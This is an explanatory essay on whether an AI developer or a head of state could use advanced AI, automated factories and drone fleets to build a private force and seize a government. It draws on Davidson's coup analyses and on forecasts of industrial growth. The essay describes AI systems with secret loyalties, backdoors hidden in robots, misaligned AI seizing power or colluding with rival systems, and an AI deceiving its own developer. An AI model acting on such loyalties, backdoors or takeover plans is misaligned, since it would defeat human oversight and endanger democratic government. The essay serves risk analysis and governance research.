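# Self-built hard power: whether an AI developer could build a military force of its own

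## What self-built hard power means and where the idea comes from

Self-built hard power is armed force that a group builds for itself and that is strong enough to overthrow a government. The term also covers industry that could quickly produce such a force. In political science, hard power is the ability to coerce people rather than persuade or attract them. "Self-built" distinguishes this force from the one used in an ordinary coup, in which the plotters take over an existing army. In the scenario behind the phrase, a company or an official who controls very advanced AI systems uses automated factories to build drones and robots, then seizes a country by using them or threatening to.

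The term "self-built hard power" comes from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford that studies the transition to AI at and beyond human level. He used it in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a long-form podcast, and explained it as creating "your own armed forces and broad economic might" to bring down the existing regime. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a written version of the argument published the same month, calls its nearest equivalent a "rapid, secret build-out of military force".

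The phrase in the report emphasizes secrecy, but the scenario that illustrates it begins with a company whose huge industrial base is publicly known, and which turns to weapons only when the government tries to break it up. Davidson's own phrase is the better name for the whole idea because it covers both a hidden arsenal and openly held industrial power.

Self-built hard power excludes a case that Davidson and colleagues mention and set aside, which they call outgrowing the state. In that case, a company with a lasting AI monopoly grows faster than the rest of the country until it owns most of the resources, perhaps without breaking a law. It would do this without using force or overthrowing the government. Individuals, as well as companies, could build a force of their own. A head of state or a senior officer could abuse military procurement to raise a personal guard and later stage a coup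 with it.

### Its place among the other ways to seize a country

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson sorts the threats into three types, which can be mixed. In a military coup, the plotters subvert the existing armed forces through a technical backdoor or by winning over the soldiers. In autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Davidson doubts that this could quickly give anyone absolute control of the United States, because changing the constitution requires supermajorities in Congress and among the states. The third type is self-built hard power, which the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found the strangest.

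Davidson and colleagues cut the subject up differently. They separate conventional coups and democratic backsliding, which AI could make easier, from coups that use military AI, and they describe four paths to the latter:

- A flawed command structure, in which the army's autonomous systems obey one person even when the orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalties, in which those systems pass their security tests but answer to someone outside the chain of command.
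- Hacking, in which someone with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else disables part of the automated army and commandeers the rest.
- The build-out, in which a group makes military systems of its own.

Self-built hard power is the only one of the four routes that works when the state has not automated its own army. A legislature that fears robot soldiers and keeps its forces human would block the other three, which are a bad command structure, hidden loyalty and a mass hack. But this would not prevent anyone from building a private force, and may make one more dangerous. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a military slow to adopt new technology, perhaps because it fears coups, gives a private builder a better chance of overtaking it.

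Building an independent force demands far more of the technology than hijacking an automated army, whose weapons the taxpayer has already bought. The builder has to design, manufacture and field an army, and then face whatever the state already owns.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No person rules alone, as the saying goes. Wiblin's example was Vladimir Putin, who cannot personally collect Russia's taxes or hold its army's guns, and so has to care what many other people want. Davidson and colleagues point out that armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and that any of these people can refuse to cooperate. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him.

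People can also resist orders without openly refusing them. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that soldiers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, while civil servants will often drag their feet over a doubtful one. He fears that an AI system could have "complete obedience" programmed in. Non-cooperation can also undo a coup that has already succeeded. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, he cites a case in Ghana where the military took power but dissatisfaction was so widespread that it could not govern well, and it handed the country back to a more democratic government. Economic power is dispersed too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

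This dependence also helps explain why arms manufacturers don't take over countries. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether a maker of fighter planes had ever staged a coup with its own planes. Davidson knew of no case and offered two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the rule of law. States also buy from several suppliers, which would all have to collude. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles. An autonomous weapon needs no crew, so its manufacturer would be making every part of a fighting force. And the market for the most capable AI might shrink to one, two or three companies, whose systems could end up designing everybody's weapons.

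Raising a private army from scratch has so far run into the same problem at an earlier stage. It takes years of work by engineers, factory workers and recruits, any of whom could reveal the project. Davidson and colleagues consider secrecy "virtually impossible" under those conditions. If AI systems did the design and robots did the manufacturing, there would be no one on site who could report the project or refuse to take part.

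All this assumes AI and robots well beyond those of April 2025. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual labourers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It examines what would follow if they did, without trying to prove that they will.

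### Exclusive access and two kinds of loyalty

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues trace the danger of such coups to three risk factors. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. Singular loyalty means that AI systems are openly built to obey one person or a small group. Secret loyalty means that an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner.

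Self-built hard power depends mainly on exclusive access to the most capable AI. If the government and rival companies had AI just as good, they could use it to spot the build-up and design defences against it. Davidson told AXRP that the AI developer, meaning the organisation that builds the most capable systems, has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get it.

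A group building its own force needs singular loyalty inside the factory, where the machines have to carry out orders that a human employee would report to the police or the press. A company that trains its own AI and faces no outside rules can train it to obey management. Secret loyalty matters less, because a group that arms itself with its own machines never has to submit them to the army's inspectors. It would need secret loyalties only if somebody else owned the factories and robots. For a company that wants to seize power through the state's army, secret loyalty is the main technical obstacle, because it must go undetected in every test that the military, the company's own staff and outside auditors can devise. Davidson points out that someone might run a new test on stored copies of a model five years later and expose the scheme.

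Filan asked Davidson whether exclusive access would be enough on its own for a head of state with no loyal AI in the army or the civil service. Davidson called the answer "basically unclear". He said it would be enough if one accepts the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI. In that case, a cluster of automated factories, perhaps under cover of a military research project, could quickly produce weapons good enough to beat a state that had never adopted them. The answer therefore depends largely on how far better design can make up for a small industrial base.

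### The record of past coups

Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, using a dataset compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were about 400 attempts in the second half of the twentieth century, which would mean that roughly half succeeded. Coups typically happen in states that combine elements of democracy and autocracy, and rarely in mature democracies.

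These figures support only the claim that people who think they can take a country by force quite often try. They don't show how often a private builder would succeed, and Davidson knows of no private group that developed a new technology and then used it to seize power over a country. The partial precedents he and Filan discussed on AXRP are not very close. A US fruit company arranged a coup in one of the original "banana republics", but the military carried it out. Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his mercenaries towards Moscow in 2023 but gave up on the way.

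Davidson's other analogies are about technology: the English longbow at Agincourt, the atomic bomb, and Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution. In each case, one state or its forces gained an advantage over foreigners. He grants that the claim that this could happen inside a single country, and fast, is new. The case for self-built hard power therefore has to rest on how it would work, since it can't be supported by how often such things have happened.

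The low troop numbers of past coups probably also make a coup by a private force look easier than it would be. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will, because they don't want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and count on no one contradicting them. Tiny forces have toppled governments this way; ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, by the count that Davidson and colleagues cite. But this method depends on each soldier suspecting that the others have already changed sides, and a company with a fleet of drones can't easily create that suspicion. It would have to convince an army whose soldiers still trust one another that resistance is hopeless, which is harder to bluff.

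### Whose orders the machines follow

Everything so far assumes that the AI systems obey their owner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin stated the assumption that the alignment problem, getting AI to do what its developers intend, has largely been solved. Davidson thinks this is the most likely outcome, with small problems along the way.

If the assumption fails, Davidson argues, misaligned AI systems that control powerful new military equipment could use it to seize power for themselves as readily as for a human. Davidson and colleagues therefore do not make their analysis depend on alignment. A leader who wrongly believes that his AI systems are loyal may still launch a coup, hold power for a while, and then lose it to them. Obvious misalignment would offer some protection, since few people would arm a system they could see was untrustworthy.

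Davidson's worry overlaps heavily with the older one about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power on their own account. The forum post that announced the report, *AI-enabled coups*, describes its threat models as carrying over to AI takeover largely "like-for-like". For self-built hard power there is at least one difference. Humans have the formal standing to found organisations and procure military equipment, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI systems without human allies would struggle to get that far. Collusion between rival developers' systems, however, is more likely in an AI takeover. If one developer's systems turn out to be misaligned, a rival's may well be too, and the two could join forces. If a developer has instead made its AI loyal to its chief executive, there is no particular reason to think that a rival has done the same, and the rival's AI might help to stop the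 attempt.

Filan tried to draw some comfort from this, arguing that a developer able to build an AI that hides its loyalty from the world ought to worry that the AI is deceiving the developer too. He questioned whether the heads of AI companies, who already have pleasant lives, would stage a coup at a one-in-twenty risk of handing the world to a machine. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and it might already have accepted a similar risk by selling the system to everybody. But he agreed that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to push its AI into the military, and that this provides some hope.

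Filan was talking about coups that use the state's own army. His point seems stronger against a company that builds an army itself, because the company would be giving an AI an arms factory without the human workers who might notice that the AI had started working for itself.

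## The case that a developer could do it

The argument that a company could arm itself and overthrow a government is a chain, in which each step is supposed to make the next one possible. As Davidson and colleagues tell it, the steps are these:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and AI starts to improve much faster.
2. One AI developer pulls far ahead of everyone else.
3. The developer puts its AI to work on weapons and gets years of military research done in months.
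4. Robots replace the people who work in factories.
5. Whoever controls the developer manufactures a force, then uses it or threatens to.

The plan determines how much a plotter needs from each step. A company that arms itself in secret needs all five steps and a lead so large that a small arsenal can beat a big army. A company that builds up civilian industry in public can leave weapons research until late, but it must stay ahead for years and needs far more robots. A head of state could have the treasury pay for the factories, but would first have to get control of the AI.

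### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

The first step matters because if AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next. Davidson puts a 40% chance on better software alone bringing as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates the research as three years would at recent rates. In that case, a developer with a four-month head start would be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier.

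No developer had reached full automation by late 2026, but two had begun to publish how close they were. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of public metrics. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and had its model Claude rate each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude estimated that it led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated itself as at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and as fully autonomous on none of it.

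OpenAI's figures also show both fast growth and continued dependence on people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Staff still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

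OpenAI updated the numbers in November in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and much less often at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

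Having AI do a quarter of a company's research does not necessarily make that research a quarter faster. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the bottleneck, and computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. People disagree about how far away a doubling is. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed in April that overall progress would double once AI made research staff about five times as fast. Anthropic thought a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it was then seeing.

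Judgement may be the last part of the job that AI takes over. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project as well as a human researcher. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks that its own staff do. According to the summary in *Our latest work*, none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

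The first step is well under way and progressed quickly in 2026. But the forecast behind the argument involves a ninefold speed-up, and the best public figure is less than twofold.

### What a lead would buy

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink. Training costs keep rising, and AI has the economics of a natural monopoly, with enormous costs up front and small ones for each extra customer. A government might also merge the projects for security. They list some opposing forces, such as cheap imitation and the theft of models, but judge them weaker. So far the market has not narrowed to one developer. The top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026 came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only moderately reassuring, because developers use their models internally for months before release, and outsiders might not see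 a lead that opened up during that time.

The claim about military research rests on an estimate of how much AI labor a developer could run. By 2030 the largest developer might have enough chips for 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so if AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the developer could run between one million and ten billion human equivalents. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American employee. Together they would equal 5 million to 50 billion workers, compared with the roughly 20 million people who work in research worldwide.

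Davidson and colleagues conclude from this that one project could put more thinking into weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That is obviously true at the top of the range but probably not at the bottom. If a tenth of the world's researchers worked on weapons, the five million AI workers at the bottom of the range would need four years to match a decade of their labour. Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end more plausible, and they add that each AI system might be ten times as productive as an ordinary expert.

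Weapons research also takes more than thinking, because somebody has to build prototypes and find out why they fail. Davidson himself said on AXRP that he doesn't expect a general-purpose model to fly the drones. He thinks the developer would have to design specialised AI systems for each kind of equipment, perhaps hundreds of them, and make them work together. He was talking about a company that wants hidden control of the state's arsenal, but a private builder would have to do the same engineering without an experienced army to test the weapons.

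The evidence for robotic factories is thinner. Anthropic and OpenAI measured work done on computers, so their results are weak evidence about machines that assemble, repair and move things. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. Davidson and colleagues concede that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

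### The secret route

Davidson described to 80,000 Hours how a developer could secretly build a small armed force in automated factories. In his scenario, AI improves so fast that the world doesn't realise how good it has become at designing weapons. He said it might go from being no help with weapons to supplying hundreds of millions of expert-level workers within a couple of years. The developer moves into robotics and opens a few factories that appear to make industrial robots but actually make large numbers of tiny military drones.

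The plan works only if the weapons are so good that a few factories can make enough of them. The longbow, one of Davidson's two analogies for such an advantage, is a poor fit. The English had already used it to beat the French at Crécy, nearly seventy years before Agincourt, so it was hardly a surprise. The longbow also required thousands of trained archers, and England eventually lost the war.

The atomic bomb is a better comparison, because a handful of weapons changed what an enemy could expect from fighting on. The United States also built it in secret in about three years. But the project took a government's money and more than 100,000 workers, and Soviet spies still found out about it. A developer would have to do something similar without a state's support, though far fewer people would be able to leak the secret.

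Davidson and colleagues discuss how a chief executive could build up industrial power in public, and add in a footnote that a direct, secret build-up of military force "seems riskier and less plausible". They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a hidden arms factory could ruin the company if discovered, whereas a company that is already pulling ahead can grow legally and decide later whether to build a force.

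A head of state could hide a military build-up more easily than a developer could, because governments have lawful reasons to buy weapons and keep quiet about them. Davidson and colleagues give the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, as an example of defence purchasing with less oversight than usual.

### The open industrial route

The open industrial route is to build, in public view, a large civilian industrial base that could later produce weapons. Davidson described a company that uses its AI in materials, energy, construction, electronics and robotics, and gradually re-equips much of the economy. Almost everyone might welcome this, because it makes the country richer. The company could then switch its factories to military production within a few months.

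Davidson and colleagues illustrate the route with an invented scenario. A company fully automates its AI development, then other office work, then physical work, and replaces all its employees. It makes years' worth of inventions in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" key officials and officers. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

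The scenario passes quickly over the time between the order and the finished drones. This breakout time is how long it takes to turn civilian factories and robots into a usable military force. In arms control, the term refers to how fast a country could produce the material for a nuclear bomb. If breakout takes a few months, as Davidson suggested, the company has to finish before the government, which already distrusts it and still has the only working army, understands what is going on and acts. A head start would help a lot, and Wiblin pointed out that such a company would probably already be a military contractor and could keep its weapons instead of delivering them.

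The company might not need to make any weapons. Davidson argued that the threat alone might be enough once people widely recognised that the company could convert its factories and seize power. This appeals to a plotter because owning factories is legal, but the threat also warns the government, which can send troops to the factories first if it believes it has months to spare. The threat is credible if the company could carry it out within days, or if the country depends so heavily on the factories that attacking them would be ruinous. Even then, the company might gain a veto over new laws and taxes more easily than control of the state.

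The developer does not have to own all this industry. Davidson mentioned networks of subsidiaries, and even independent firms that rely on the same AI because they can't compete without it. The developer could leave backdoors in these firms' robots and take them over later. That would need much less capital, but the owners would have to miss the backdoors when they inspected the robots.

### How small a force could be enough

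Wiblin asked whether a coup would take millions of drones. Davidson thought it might take "as few as just 10,000", though he didn't derive the number from anything. His estimate also depended on the AI being very good at political strategy, building alliances and making its force look stronger than it was. The drones would seize a few important places and intimidate important people, without having to defeat the army.

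Historical support comes from coups by tiny forces. Besides the ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the 150 who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon. They took the numbers from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

Gabon doesn't belong on a list of successful coups. Davidson and colleagues date the coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops flew in and put President M'Ba back in office within days. The plotters had dealt with their own army but could not counter a foreign one that took no part in Gabonese politics. In a way, the French troops are the closest parallel in these cases to a private drone force, since they came from outside, were better equipped and won quickly. But they had the backing of a state and were restoring a president.

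The other two cases were real coups, but insiders carried out both. Soglo was a general who had taken power by force, and soldiers from his own army removed him. Jerry Rawlings, who led the coup in Ghana, was a former air force officer who had already ruled the country once and had supporters among the soldiers. When ten insiders try to overthrow a government, the rest of the army has to wonder how many others support them.

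This matters so much because, in Singh's view, soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. Davidson said on AXRP that a coup is a coordination problem with more than one stable outcome. Each unit will resist or stand aside depending on what it expects the others to do, so they may all stand aside even if most of them dislike the new ruler. Besides using the radio, plotters may gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

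On this account, a tenth of an army can win because the other nine tenths can't safely ask one another what they think. But Davidson agreed with Filan that a third of an army would lose to the other two thirds if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. If a company's drones attacked the capital, the army's soldiers would be in roughly the same position as that two thirds. They would also have less reason to hold back, since shooting down a drone doesn't kill a comrade.

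Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why troops fail to intervene, and some of them would still help a private force. Its drones could frighten or kill commanders, and confusion and inertia could keep units in barracks for the first few hours. A company would find it much harder to arrange popular support, or the appearance of it. But if it were allied with a sitting president, soldiers would have an apparently lawful order to stand aside. An automated army might stand aside even without such an order. Davidson suggested on AXRP that if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. However, an army's AI might treat an attack by a private company simply as an attack, not as a constitutional crisis.

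So 10,000 drones might capture a capital, but past coups give little reason to think they could hold a country whose army kept fighting. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, many of them at bases abroad or on submarines, where a force that had seized Washington could not reach them. Without allies inside the army, a developer would need either weapons that made the army's size irrelevant or a force many times larger, which it could build only if its factories multiplied very quickly.

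## How fast automated industry could grow

An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating growth in physical production that begins once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. A manufacturer today can order more machines, but it needs people to run them, so the supply of workers eventually limits its output. Robots that could do every job in a factory, including making more robots, would remove that limit.

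Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar tried to estimate how fast automated industry could grow in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has sped up its own research, and to go more slowly at first. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but even with a perfect robot design, it would need years to build millions of robots.

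### Three stages, from directed workers to tiny machines

In the first stage, people still do the manual work but AI directs them, perhaps through wearable cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, based on three rough factors. Better guidance might make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today. Better planning might triple the average firm's productivity, matching the top firms. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to 10.

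This multiplication treats labour as the only limit on output. Twice as many workers would also need more machines, steel and electricity, so tenfold seems high for a country that starts with its present factories. David Manheim, whom a reader quoted in a forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, argued instead that the paper may have greatly underestimated the gain if the best workers are many times better than the average.

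In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would have needed about two years to duplicate that capital if they had made nothing but factories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. They leave out the cost of labour because they expect that running factories day and night would more than make up for it.

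Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a share of an existing factory. Doubling the robot population would also require new factories, and building those in weeks would be prohibitively expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would do the engineering and management cheaply.

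The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doubling would take. Its main text puts it at "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the cost records of other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, a doubling time that starts at one year would fall to about three weeks after 12 doublings, which would take a little under six years. If it takes five, the same fall would take more than nine years.

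The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build whatever physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar treat a doubling time of days or weeks as its limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One forum reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and thought the animals showed, if anything, a minimum for the top speed. However, machines that replicate an economy also have to make mines, power stations and chip factories, while a rat only has to make another rat from food that other organisms have grown, so the animals are weak evidence for either a maximum or a minimum.

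### Binder's estimate from US industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure from much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

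He sets out the method in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). If nobody consumes or exports anything, everything the economy makes goes to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Rx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the material that production uses up, such as the steel in a car. Rx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital required for every industry to grow at the rate g. Solving for g gives the fastest growth that all the industries can sustain together. Davidson and Hadshar's comparison of $2.6 trillion with $5.4 trillion is a crude version of this calculation with a single industry.

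Binder then adds the things that would slow growth down. These are his results for plants that run around the clock with normal downtime, where each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
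| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of the robots hardly affects how fast automated industry could grow, but consumption affects it a great deal, because resources used for food or housing can't go into new factories. Binder expects competition between firms and countries to keep consumption down.

All of these figures assume an economy already arranged for growth, unlike today's. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would need to reach 17%. Binder thinks total output would take several years to double for the first time, partly because the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce, and electricity generation would take about four years. But he assumes that technology stays fixed at 2017 methods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where he lets producers adapt their methods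 to robots, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

The two estimates of about a year do not independently confirm each other. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their preferred method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his. Both estimates also assume that machines can do all the work.

Economists who drop that assumption get very different results. Jones and Tonetti, in a preliminary paper, find that automation would leave output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher in 2060. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others. Their weakest input is the pace of automation, which they had ChatGPT estimate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and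 production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That works if most people can learn the leftover tasks. He concedes that full automation may never come, and says that whether it will is a question about technology, not economics.

### What robot makers can produce now

Epoch AI's researchers started from the other end, with the robots that factories actually make. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that yearly production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types:

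| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoids are the fastest-growing type of robot, but Denain and Rivière distrust the trend. The numbers are tiny, and because humanoids can't yet do much useful work, most buyers want them for research or publicity.

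Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. Investment would surge, but factories would still take time to build. A new one takes six to nine months in China when everything goes well, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a US car plant can take as little as six months. In the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with the government paying.

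Parts would also run short, above all precision reducers. These gears sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise output ten- to thirtyfold. If the rush came at the end of 2027, they would expect world production to reach at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

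The three-year and one-year figures can both be right because they rest on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Binder assumes that robots already do everything. But before robots can take over, the first few million will have to come from factories much like the ones Epoch AI studied. A developer with a lead of only months over its rivals could use up that lead waiting for buildings and gears.

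### Who owned the robot factories in late 2026

One AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI, already had a close connection to a humanoid factory. xAI is part of SpaceX, and Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla. Tesla began early production of its Optimus humanoid at Fremont, California, in October 2026, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). The line can in principle make a million robots a year, about 60 times the world's humanoid output in 2025. That is twice as many as the current supply of reducers would allow, and Optimus also has unusually complicated hands. Musk said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million a year. By December he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

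Tesla and SpaceX remained separate companies, though committees at both were reviewing a possible merger in November and had announced no terms (EconoTimes, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, puts Musk's share of the votes at 84% in SpaceX but only 20% in Tesla, and estimates that he could hold about 74% in a merged company. That would give him secure control of both an AI developer and a humanoid robot factory.

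OpenAI was further behind. It is developing its own humanoid and hopes to show it publicly in 2027 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company broke up its robotics team because its general-purpose models turned out to be able to control robots directly, and it moved the researchers into its main AI groups. This gives some support to Binder's view that an AI able to do any remote job could also run a robot, but it doesn't make the robots any quicker to build.

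### Outgrowing a country or the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines what such growth could do for the country that leads in AI. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if automation lets a country turn output into more labour, and labour into more output, its growth rate may rise with its size. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. On this curve, a country that starts larger grows faster, so its lead widens until it produces nearly everything.

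This simple picture doesn't hold if countries trade, because the smaller ones can pool their economies and grow as one. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But Britain's rise took generations and left it far short of half of world output, and other countries meanwhile copied its machines. Davidson considers copying the most serious objection, and concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

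It is also unclear how much power a larger economy would bring. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, replied to Davidson that the US already has an economy 15 times the size of Russia's and still can't dominate Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. This objection is much weaker when the challenger is a domestic company, because a government could hardly use nuclear weapons against factories in its own cities.

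A company can coordinate its decisions more easily than a country and can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, but it starts with far less capital. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. If its rivals will catch up in nine months, its capital has to double every month to overtake theirs in time. With yearly doublings, it would need nearly nine years. He called it plausible but unlikely that a company would overtake its rivals this way.

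Daniel Kokotajlo was less doubtful. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he had argued from historical cases that a project could gain an overwhelming lead even if AI improved gradually. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that a company might outgrow everyone else by trading with them. It would sell software, drugs and entertainment, and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build robot industry that it kept for itself. Once that industry could sustain itself, the company would no longer need customers. Competitors who took its products apart would learn too slowly, because they would work at human speed while the company's AI kept advancing.

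Davidson replied that the company would need other firms' cooperation and they could charge a lot for it. His example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, poach its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson expected that going around ASML would take many months, which is as long as the lead might last.

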